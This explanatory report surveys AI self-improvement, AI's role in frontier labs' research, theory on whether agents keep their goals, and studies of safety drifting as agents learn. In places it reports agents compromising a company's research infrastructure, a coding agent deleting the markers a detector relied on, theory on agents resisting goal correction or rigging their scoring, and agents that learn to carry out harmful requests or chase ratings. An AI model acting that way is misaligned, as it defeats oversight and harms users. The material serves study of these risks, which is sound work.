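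In Song and colleagues' repeated rounds, the chance of succeeding at least once rose when the model had a few attempts but fell when it had many. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found a similar pattern in models trained with reliable verifiers. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had enough attempts. This is a problem for a self-improving system because it loses the rare successes that the next round would need to learn from.

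The Darwin Gödel Machine uses an archive to guard against the same problem in code. Two ancestors of its best SWE-bench agent, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A system that discarded every lower-scoring version would have lost both. A run without the archive gained only 3 points in total.

### Fitting the test and running out of gains

A search that tries dozens of agents and keeps the highest scorer will select partly for luck and for fit to the test's quirks. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent solved 38 per cent of the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, but 30.7 per cent of the full benchmark. The starting agent had scored about 14 per cent on both, so roughly 7 of the 24 points gained during the search did not carry over to the full benchmark.

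Gains also shrank when the researchers changed other conditions. The agent that developed on SWE-bench did well on Polyglot, scoring 28.9 per cent, but the agent that developed on Polyglot scored only 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench, 4.5 points above the initial agent's score. When Zhang and colleagues put two Claude models in the Polyglot agent's scaffold, which had developed around o3-mini, each gained little more than 1 point. They interpret this as evidence that the improvements are general, but the SWE-bench results support that view much better.

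Hyperagents face the same pressure, and the researchers used separate validation tasks to select agents in the two jobs that involved imitating human judgements. Even so, a strong starting point left little room for improvement. When they began with a mathematics grader designed by people, 200 iterations raised its accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1 to 60.1 per cent and barely changed the average size of its errors.

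*Hyperagents* reports that improvement levels off within a few hundred iterations. The mathematics graders stopped at around 0.64, so reaching the maximum possible score doesn't explain the plateau. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the fixed tasks and scoring limit progress, and propose letting the tasks become harder as the agents improve. The frozen model is probably another limit. A better scaffold can help a model use what it knows, but it can't supply an insight that the model couldn't produce in any number of attempts.

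The Darwin Gödel Machine might have improved further with more than 80 iterations, but finding out would be expensive, at about $275 per iteration on SWE-bench. A system could instead retrain its own model as well as rewrite its scaffold. Zhang and colleagues leave that to future work because of the computing it would take.

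## Is AI now improving AI at the companies that build it?

At Anthropic and OpenAI, AI models now do much of the work of building the next models. It is less clear whether this is making models improve faster. Developers publish many figures on how much AI contributes to their research, but few on how much it speeds up progress. The most careful public estimate suggests that better models don't yet help research enough for progress to keep accelerating on its own, though small changes in its assumptions would reverse that conclusion.

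### One system or a whole company

A self-modifying agent such as the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own code, and the rewritten agent makes the next change. At an AI company, staff use one model to write training code, run experiments and fix faults, then train a separate model, leaving the first model's weights unchanged. The improvement is in the company's research process, which consists of people, chips and data as well as models.

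Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs its own successor, and acknowledges that the company's models haven't reached that point. Looser definitions only require a technology to contribute to its own improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that almost any technology would meet those definitions.

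AI's contribution to a company's progress is also hard to determine. The Darwin Gödel Machine experiment could be repeated with the original agent making every change, but nobody can rerun a year at Anthropic with the previous year's models. The company also hired people and bought chips during that year. A better successor is therefore weak evidence that the earlier model helped.

People can still interrupt the process. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in July the company temporarily shut down a service used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In August it restricted its new model Astra to more secure environments. Over the following week, in the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, but other models took up about 85 per cent of the amount freed, so the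 total fell much less. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist was meanwhile calling on the whole industry to slow down.

Staff still decide what to work on and what to release, but they see very little of the work in between. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working on its main internal platform at any one time. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and a second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. Only about 50 cases a week reach a person.

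### Share of work, speed of work and speed of progress

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours: 40 writing code, 40 waiting for experiments to run, and 20 choosing experiments and interpreting the results. The team hands all the coding to agents, which do it ten times as fast. The project now takes 4 + 40 + 20 = 64 hours.

Coding used to take 40 of the project's 100 hours. AI agents now do it ten times as fast, in 4 hours, so the whole project takes 64 hours and is only 1.56 times as fast. The agents' share of the work is 40 per cent if measured by the old hours, but just 6 per cent if measured by the new ones. Models may improve by less than a factor of 1.56, since later ideas may be worth less than earlier ones. If the company's chips were already fully used, teams that finish their code sooner will wait longer for their experiments.

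The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as the company's Claude models write more code. The slowest steps limit the speed of the whole process, which engineers know as Amdahl's law. Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* notes that the real gain in productivity is unclear.

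Measures of working speed have similar problems. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, divides the estimated time a task would take without AI by the time it takes with AI. It estimates the time with AI by adding up the ten-minute windows in which a person typed at least one message. If an agent takes two hours to finish a task that would take six hours without AI, and its user types in only two of those windows, the user has spent 20 minutes instead of six hours, a factor of 18, but the result arrives in a third of the time. The factor of 18 is a fair measure of the attention saved, as long as the user would have done the task anyway, but not of how fast the research moves.

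### Anthropic's index

In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype of its R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without any human in the loop.

When a training run slows down at AL3, an engineer closely directs the investigation and the model carries out large parts of it. At AL4, the engineer asks the model to find and fix the cause, and supervises while it does most of the work. At AL5, the model would notice the slowdown itself, decide what to do, test a fix and put it into use.

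Anthropic uses the word "leads" for AL4. It estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report, gives the earlier figure as 1 per cent in March. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas measured had reached AL5. "Leads" is a generous word, because a person still chooses the task and supervises it, and a research assistant who worked this way would not normally be said to lead the project.

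The index is an oversight scale, like the driving levels for cars, and a system can rise on it without learning anything while in use. It measures the share of work done, not speed. If the work at AL4 is mostly tasks that were never a bottleneck, the index could double with little effect on how soon the next model is ready.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from internal records, including Slack messages. These models might overrate the contribution of models like themselves. Agents also leave detailed logs, while much of a researcher's thinking goes unrecorded. Both problems could inflate the 26 per cent figure, but a constant bias would have inflated the February figure too. The rise is therefore probably real, provided that the raters and the kinds of records stayed comparable.

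### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour drew the most attention. OpenAI calculates it by comparing how long its agents run with how long its staff work, counting eight hours as a workday. One agent running around the clock for each researcher would give a ratio of 3, even if it achieved nothing. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly describes the figure as the amount of work handed to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace.

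OpenAI's other data tell us more about what the agents do. Among tasks whose outcome OpenAI could determine, success rates generally rose from January to July at several levels of difficulty. But people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This fits the definition, which requires only that the agents work under direction, but it falls far short of being able to hand over a project and get back a finished result.

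OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by phase of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating findings. Every category grew between January and August, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the output. Some of the practical help seems to have removed obstacles for researchers, because several teams that held office hours for people with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them.

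Each researcher also ran more experiments, with a record in August. OpenAI cautions that its computing power had also grown significantly, so agents may not be the only cause. It expects overall progress to lag behind these measures, because the tasks hardest to automate will become bottlenecks. Still, it reports a broad impression among staff that agents are meaningfully accelerating research.

### Two open-ended research projects

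In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could move from well-defined tasks to whole research projects. They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike the data it can handle. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, separate credit for computing experiments, and access to the web. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have found the results online. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' work.

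Both agents completed the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a forecast about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The reviewers still rated the papers poorly, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would help, which the reviewer called a "huge leap".

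That agent's own automated reviewer had made the same criticism, that six failed statistics don't establish a general absence. Neither agent's self-review recommended acceptance in any of the many rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of rethinking the study, and both finished with more than half of their model credit unspent. They seem to have been better at recognising good answers than at producing them, a gap that some self-improving systems exploit. But since both papers deserved rejection, Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the automated reviews recognised quality or would have rejected any paper.

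A rerun of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own scaffold, reproduced nearly all the failures. The evidence is still thin because it covers only two research questions, the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Both companies have since released stronger models.

The larger uncertainty is how much AI development depends on this kind of research, which Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. If most gains come from raising a number that a computer can check, such as the speed of a training program, agents with poor judgement could still contribute a lot. Their judgement may also be better over short stretches. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time, while Claude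 models from 2025 did so 50 per cent of the time. But a system that often chooses a good next step might still fail to notice, days later, that the whole project needs a different approach.

### Has AI made progress faster?

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score. A company can plot this score over time to check whether its models are improving faster than before. Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos Preview and found that the slope had increased. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the method, the company attributed the change to advances by human researchers, not to help from AI. The summary also notes that the slope reflects the work that went into a model and can't be used to tell what that model will contribute to the next one.

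Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, reports no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. This is the closest thing to a direct company statement on the speed of progress. It is much less dramatic than the rise from 1 to 26 per cent on the automation index, but both can be true because Claude can lead many tasks without doubling the overall pace. The finding also leaves room for a smaller effect, such as progress 1.5 times as fast as it would have been without AI.

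Like the index, it is a company's assessment of itself. METR had criticised an earlier self-assessment, in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR warns that staff surveys about AI's effect on productivity are hard to calibrate, and argues that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI research is fully automated.

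More recently, METR carried out an investigation inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, using internal data, benchmark scores for unreleased models and staff interviews. The website Globaia summarises the result as "~2× pace of progress" and mentions well-specified tasks. This second-hand figure should carry little weight by itself, since it could mean twice last year's pace or twice the pace without AI. It also doesn't necessarily conflict with the system card. Progress might double because a company has more chips and staff, and agents help most with well-specified tasks.

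### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and chips stayed fixed. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires *k*, the exponent in the earlier growth equation, to be above 1. Their calculation covers a loop in which better algorithms produce more capable models, which make research more effective, which leads to even better algorithms.

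| Link in the loop | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Research to algorithms | Lasting percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1 per cent more research effort | About 1 |
| Algorithms to capability | ECI points gained as algorithmic efficiency grows, per unit of its natural logarithm | About 6.5 |
| Capability to research | Proportional gain in research effort from one more ECI point | *r*, unknown |

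Algorithmic efficiency means how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. It has roughly tripled every year, so each year the same result takes about a third as much computation. Staff numbers and computing power at the leading companies have also roughly tripled each year. Since research effort and efficiency have grown at the same rate, the first value is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. The second comes from comparing models' ECI scores with the computation used to train them, assuming that better algorithms help in the same way as more computation. By this estimate, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds 0.065 ECI points.

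The loop sustains itself if the product of the three values is above 1:

1 × 6.5 × *r* > 1, so *r* > 0.15

One more ECI point must therefore make research at least 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual value by starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its coding agent. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic staff surveyed about Mythos Preview estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point (1.09<sup>16</sup> is about 4). The product of the three values is then about 0.6, well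 short of 1. At 15 per cent per point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold.

The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give only 2 to 4 per cent per point. Research also needs computing power, so a gain in each person's output raises total research effort by a smaller proportion. These are good reasons to think the loop was below the threshold on average over the period.

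However, an average can hide a recent change. Suppose the first 8 of the 16 points made staff only 20 per cent more productive, because early coding agents were unreliable. The last 8 would then have to multiply productivity by 3.3 to reach a fourfold gain, or about 16 per cent per point, which is just above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect of each point has been growing and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

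The threshold is also uncertain. One estimate they list has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year when all stages of training are counted. If research effort still triples each year, the first value in the table becomes 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below their estimate of 9. The threshold would be higher if research effort is growing faster than the calculation assumes, without a matching rise in progress. OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. The calculation is therefore more useful as a guide to what companies should measure than as proof that the loop is weak.

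Even a loop above the threshold might accelerate progress only briefly. If a chip already runs a program at 50 per cent of its maximum efficiency, agents can at most double the program's speed. Some improvements in algorithms also seem to help only in very large training runs, so they may bring little benefit once a company stops adding chips. And agents could get much better at AI research that computers can check, but improve much less at other work. However, the calculation leaves out the revenue from better models, which companies can use to buy more chips. Progress could therefore accelerate through growing investment even if the research loop remained too weak to accelerate it alone.

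*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a "reproduction number" for AI research, which compares how strongly AI improvements feed back into AI research with how quickly further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles. The paper shows that the number can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be rapid while the number stays below 1, so the speed of progress isn't enough to tell which side of 1 it is on.

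The least certain quantity is still how much more research a company gets done when its models improve by one point. Cunningham and colleagues would like a randomised trial, which a company could run by giving some of its research teams a new model a few weeks before the others. They also want companies to publish how much of their research budget they spend on running AI agents, since they found almost no data on this. Outsiders may soon be able to check more of this. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access to internal systems and data comparable to what its employees have.

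## Do a system's goals survive its own learning?

Adaptive autonomy, by definition, leaves the goal as people set it, but a real system may not still fit that definition after a year of learning. Theorists have long argued about whether a rational machine would keep its final goal while rewriting the rest of itself. Recent experiments have tested the narrower question of whether today's AI agents still respect their developers' limits after learning from their own work. Often the agents don't, even when all of that work was harmless.

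### The case for goal preservation

Theorists usually describe a machine's final goal as a utility function, which scores outcomes. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. A rational agent judges every option by its present goal, so it rejects a change to that goal because its future self would work towards something else, making the present goal less likely to be achieved. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that would resist being changed to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

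The argument covers final goals only, so the same agent will still change its instrumental goals whenever it finds a better route.

Omohundro uses "drive" for a tendency that will be present unless designers counteract it, and he allows for exceptions in which a system would accept a change to its goals. According to *Rational agents have universal drives*, a system that has become very poor might accept payment for adding a marketer's products to its goals. A defeated military system might accept a change that preserves part of its goals if the alternative is destruction. These exceptions follow the same reasoning, since each change is the best option available for serving the system's present goals.

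Nick Bostrom makes the same argument in *Superintelligence* and warns that an AI with the goal of making paper clips might improve itself far beyond human ability, keep its goal throughout, and turn the whole universe into paper clips. But Totschnig points out that the argument also gives its supporters hope, because a machine that began with the goal of serving humanity would keep that goal too.

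### Totschnig's three objections

Totschnig calls this reasoning the "finality argument" and raises three objections to it, of which only the last is meant to be decisive.

People sometimes change their deepest goals, for instance when someone gives up a political cause to devote herself to her family, so perhaps a machine could too. Those who think a machine's final goal would stay fixed reply that such a person never had a single final goal. Evolution and upbringing gave her competing motives, and a different one became dominant. Engineers, they argue, can give a machine one well-defined goal. Totschnig grants that this is probably true in some cases. The reply is less convincing for language models, whose dispositions come from huge amounts of text by people with conflicting aims.

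Being able to reconsider a goal also seems to be part of intelligence. A person who wanted to turn everything into office supplies would seem mad to us. Bostrom answers that an AI may think very differently from us, so it might not find the goal absurd, and it may consider itself consistent when we would call it obstinate. This is a good answer, because skill at reaching a goal doesn't depend on whether the goal is sensible. A chess program, for example, plays just as well when nothing important depends on the game.

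Totschnig's decisive objection is that a goal depends on the agent's understanding of the world, which changes as the agent learns. One thing that can change is what the goal means. Suppose an AI with the goal of making paper clips had used up all the paper and everyone who might use the clips. It would have to decide whether the bent wires it was making still counted as paper clips, and if it foresaw that they wouldn't, it would stop much earlier. Precise technical terms don't remove the problem, because they rest on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. For example, we would hardly know how to follow an instruction to collect phlogiston today, because it refers to a substance that chemists once believed burning things gave off.

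Bostrom accepts that an AI might come to understand its goal differently from its programmers, but hopes that a well-chosen goal would still guide it. Totschnig replies that nobody can predict how a superhuman AI would see the world, and treats its reinterpretation of the goal as full autonomy in practice. That seems too strong, since the text of an old constitution still limits what judges can decide even when they reinterpret it.

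The other part of Totschnig's objection is that a general intelligence would understand that a goal has force only if some value supports it, and would adopt only goals that passed this test. The best reply is that an agent can understand a standard without acting on it. A chess program could store every book on ethics and still choose its moves by their chance of winning. An agent would give up a goal as invalid only if something in its make-up made validity matter to it, and a defender can say that this was part of its final goal from the start. Totschnig's argument makes goal change likely for machines that respond to reasons as people do, but it doesn't establish that every highly capable machine would respond this way.

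*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (Dennis, 2020), a computer scientist's reply to Totschnig, describes a simpler way for goals to change. A perfect model of reality would have to be as complex as reality itself, so every agent works with an imperfect one. An agent that would never knowingly alter its utility function might therefore do so by mistake. Dennis adds that real systems often lack the time to find the best action and settle for one that is good enough. The argument that changing goals is never the best option has less force for such systems.

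### Judging by the present goal or the future one

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out mathematically when the argument for goal preservation holds. One of their examples is a chess-playing AI that types its moves and has the goal of winning. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that gives the maximum score whatever happens.

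Suppose the AI has ten games left, and a win scores 1 and a loss 0. If it keeps its goal, it will win six of them. If it enters the command, it will no longer have any reason to play well and will win only one. It can compare the two options by adding up the scores it expects:

value = *u*(game 1) + *u*(game 2) + … + *u*(game 10)

The answer depends on whether *u* is the utility function it has now or the one it would have afterwards, and on whether it foresees how badly it would play. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three types of agent:

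| Type of agent | Utility function it uses | Wins it expects after the command | Value of keeping the goal | Value of entering the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Present | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Hedonistic | Future | Irrelevant, as every game scores 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Present | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The realistic agent keeps its goal and the hedonistic agent changes it. The ignorant agent might do either, because it assumes it will keep playing as it does now.

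Everitt and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. For a hedonistic agent, switching to a utility function that always gives the maximum score is an optimal choice. A realistic agent that starts with the best possible policy makes only changes that are harmless by its original utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) already contained a proof that an agent won't change its utility function if it modifies itself only for a definite gain. The newer proof also covers realistic agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

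A rational agent is therefore sure to keep its goal only if it judges the future by its present utility function and foresees how a modification will affect its behaviour. The theorem assumes this foresight. Dennis challenges that assumption, and Everitt and colleagues call relaxing it an important next step.

Even a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in its goal. If they wanted it to learn gradually what people value, it may have a reason to modify itself so that it stops learning. It might also leave its utility function alone and tamper with the chess program so that every game registers as a win. One of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents did something similar when it deleted the markers that a detector relied on.

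### Trained networks have no utility function to protect

The chess AI has a utility function that someone could print out, and at some point it can accept or reject a new one. A language model has no such function and faces no such choice. Its behaviour comes from tendencies that training left in billions of weights, combined with the developer's instructions and the user's request. The formula for reward or error used in training is part of the training program, and the finished model doesn't use it when it acts.

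Most learning also happens without any decision by the learner. When a reinforcement learning program adjusts a model's weights so that it solves more puzzles, the model doesn't compare its old goals with its new ones. Everitt and colleagues don't count an ordinary reinforcement learner as modifying itself. In their framework it follows a single policy throughout, because its learning rule already determines how it will respond to anything that might happen. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a learning rule that slowly wears away something the designers cared about.

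An agent that edits its own notes comes closer to the theory because it chooses what to save. But if it saves a note because the note would have helped with the last task, without considering how it will affect later tasks, the agent resembles the ignorant agent.

Researchers can't observe a language model's goals directly, so they study its behaviour, usually by counting how often it refuses harmful requests before and after learning. An agent that obeys a request it used to refuse may give less weight to avoiding harm, but it may also no longer recognise the harm, or have become able to complete a task it used to fail at.

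### Four ways to drift

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested how agents' safety is affected when they change their own model, memory, tools or workflow. They use "misevolution" to mean changes an agent makes to itself that lead to undesirable or harmful results nobody intended.

Researchers compared models before and after training on problems or lessons that a system had made for itself, including several *Absolute Zero* models, which wrote their own programming puzzles. Every model trained on self-made data became less safe. In a run of 200 training steps, with a test every ten steps, safety declined gradually. An agent that operates a computer lost its ability to refuse some harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites.

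The self-made data contained nothing openly harmful. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened safety, so the cause may be further training in general, whether or not the model writes the data itself. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one *Absolute Zero* model's rate of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its level before self-training.

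Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B do three rounds of software repairs and save strategies to its memory. When they then asked it for harmful code with those strategies in its prompt, it refused far less often than before, although its weights had not changed.

They also gave seven leading models memories in the form of records of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In one case, the records showed that earlier patients had rated reassurance highly, and the model told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. On average, the models acted against the interests of users or others in 71.8 per cent of the 40 cases, and never did so without the memories. The researchers wrote these memories by hand, so the result shows that misleading memories can cause this behaviour, but not how often an agent will form such memories itself.

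In a longer simulation, a customer service agent's memory grew naturally. The agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had linked refunds with good ratings, and its safety had fallen sharply. Shao and colleagues used only ten test questions each time, so the exact rates are rough, but the reason for the change is clear from the logs.

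**Tools.** Agents wrote a tool for one task and reused it in a similar task where security mattered, such as unpacking an archive that might contain a malicious file path. Across eight models, 65.5 per cent of the cases ended unsafely. When deciding whether to turn public code with hidden malware into a tool, the best of six models refused only 7.28 per cent of the time. When told to check for safety first, it refused 69 per cent of the time. These are serious weaknesses but poor evidence of drift, because an agent could write an insecure tool before it had learned anything, and could miss malware without its goals having changed.

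A program spent 20 rounds looking for a better workflow for calling a model on coding tasks. The best workflow generated three answers and combined them. The combining step tended to prefer the more detailed answer, which for a harmful request could be the more dangerous one.

The memory and workflow tests used the same set of requests for harmful code:

| Measure (%) | Before | After | After, with a warning in the prompt |
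|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: requests refused | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| Memory: attacks that succeeded | 0.6 | 20.6 | 13.1 |
| Workflow: attacks that succeeded | 54.4 | 83.1 | 77.5 |

Warning the memory agent to treat its notes as references and decide independently helped, but the agent was still far less safe than it had been without the notes. The model in the workflow test failed on more than half of the requests even before optimisation, so the optimisation worsened a safeguard that was already weak.

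### Later experiments on harmless experience

Shao and colleagues' coding agent might have stopped refusing simply because its prompt had become longer. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by measuring how many harmful requests agents carried out after gathering experience only from harmless web and household tasks. The agents' weights stayed frozen. In a control condition, the researchers removed the experience and lengthened the instructions by the same amount. The table gives the percentage of harmful web requests that succeeded.

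| Model | Before | With experience | Longer instructions, no experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Length alone made little difference, so the content of the experience must explain most of the rise. In another experiment, which used experience collected in advance, harmful requests succeeded more often in all 21 combinations of seven models and three tests, though some increases were below two percentage points. Retrieving more memories at once made one agent even less safe. When agents kept learning as they worked, their safety fell early and none returned to its original level.

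Zhao and colleagues think the cause is that successful experience is about how to act and hardly ever about when to refrain. For example, a household robot that has learned to light a stove safely has a procedure ready when someone asks it to start a fire. Zhao's team read cases in which a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and most fitted this explanation. In some, however, the memory had only helped the agent produce output in the right format. This was the main cause in 5 per cent of GPT-4o's web cases, 26.5 per cent of its household cases and 38.9 per cent of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's household cases. Those agents may have been just as willing to act unsafely without the memory, so part of the measured decline in safety probably reflects greater competence rather than less caution.

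Adding memories of refusals made the agents safer, but they also began to refuse harmless requests. A company therefore has to choose between an agent that learns only from its successes and becomes too compliant, and a less useful one that also learns from its refusals.

Comparing an agent before and after learning leaves some doubt about whether a particular lesson caused a particular failure, so Das and colleagues ran each learning agent alongside a copy that couldn't learn. They built 48 sequences of tasks for a simulated personal assistant, each with five tasks to learn from and five to test safety. The assistant could revise its instructions, its handling of memory or its tools. For example, after feedback on one task, it might adopt a rule to give fuller information and later send someone access details they didn't need.

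With all three models tested, learning led to safety failures that the paired copies avoided, whichever part of the assistant had changed. The learning agents also completed more tasks in every combination but one. However, Das and colleagues deliberately searched for failures. They kept only safety tests that a non-learning agent could pass, then rewrote tasks until the learning agent failed and the copy didn't. That selection partly explains the copies' clean record, and the failure rates don't measure how often an ordinary assistant would go wrong. One model, Kimi K2.5, both rewrote the tasks and judged the results. The experiment is good evidence that useful lessons can cause later harm, which is the possibility it was designed to test.

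None of these agents demonstrably adopted a new final goal. The customer service agent's job was still to help customers, but in practice it came to pursue high ratings. This is close to Totschnig's point that a goal can keep its name while its meaning shifts, although here the shift took only one misleading rating and no new understanding of the world. The evidence supports a worry that an agent's limits and its interpretation of its goals can fade as it learns, but it does little to show whether a far more capable machine would deliberately give itself a new purpose.

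### Testing a system that keeps changing

A safety test before release measures the system as it was on the day of the test. If the customer service agent had passed an inspection at round 50, the result would have been out of date ten rounds later. Regular tests should detect the kind of gradual decline found in model training, but a sudden change can do damage between tests.

Regular tests also have to be large. Suppose learning raises the share of harmful requests that an agent carries out from zero to 3 per cent. A test with ten harmful requests would miss the change about 74 per cent of the time, since 0.97<sup>10</sup> is 0.74. A test with 100 would miss it about 5 per cent of the time. An operator who ran the larger test after every new note would spend far more on testing than on the agent's work.

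Monitoring the changes themselves may take less work. Shao and colleagues recommend scanning every new tool for weaknesses and having another model recheck it before the agent uses it in a new setting, though they didn't test this. Das and colleagues found that the learning agents' written reasoning also differed from that of the copies, and that monitoring it could reduce unsafe behaviour with few false alarms. *SAHOO* (2026) proposes measuring drift in every cycle of self-improvement against thresholds set during calibration, and adding a training penalty when a change breaks a safety constraint. All of these methods depend on someone specifying the right constraint.

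For weapons, even close monitoring may not be enough. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) argue that a weapon that can learn in real time and alter its own program almost certainly can't go through the testing and validation needed to make its use permissible. They conclude that a general definition of autonomous weapons shouldn't require learning, because that requirement would settle the debate about such weapons in advance.

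The EU's AI Act permits learning after release, but sets conditions for high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring and credit scoring. Article 15(4) requires developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs, and to take measures against any loops that remain. For example, if a hiring program learns from the careers of a company's employees and rarely recommends women as engineers, its data will include few women who succeeded in that job, and after its next update it may recommend even fewer.

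This wording fits the refund agent's loop of refunds, ratings and more refunds quite well, although customer service would not usually count as high-risk. It fits Zhao and colleagues' results less well, because their agents did harmless tasks correctly and the problem appeared only when someone made a harmful request.

Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. But if the system continues to learn, changes to it and its performance don't count as substantial when the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The hiring program's provider might state that the weights will change every month and that the error rate will stay below 5 per cent for both men and women. An update within those limits wouldn't need a new assessment.

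This is a sensible compromise, and it avoids invalidating a system's certificate with every update. But a provider can set limits only on what it thinks to measure. Shao and colleagues' coding agent could have met a target for software repair even as its refusals of harmful requests fell by 45 percentage points. Documentation for such a system would have to set limits on unwanted behaviour as well as on task performance.

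### Should machines be fully autonomous?

In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi and colleagues argue that reducing the risks of AI requires responsible human oversight, and that nobody should build systems that develop their own objectives without it. They give twelve arguments, answer six counterarguments, and list recent cases of misaligned values and other harms.

In *AI Autonomy*, Liu, Mazumder and colleagues (2023) argue that it is time to make AI agents fully autonomous, because the world is too varied for engineers to prepare an agent for everything it will meet. They want an agent to notice when it meets something new, gather its own training data, and learn without waiting for engineers to retrain it. One of their examples is a hotel robot that greets guests by name. When it sees a face it doesn't know, it asks for the guest's name, takes some pictures and learns to recognise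 that person.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. The hotel robot decides when to learn and what to ask, but people gave it the job of greeting guests, so it has adaptive rather than full autonomy. If staff can inspect and delete what it has learned, the robot isn't the kind of system Adewumi and colleagues want to rule out.

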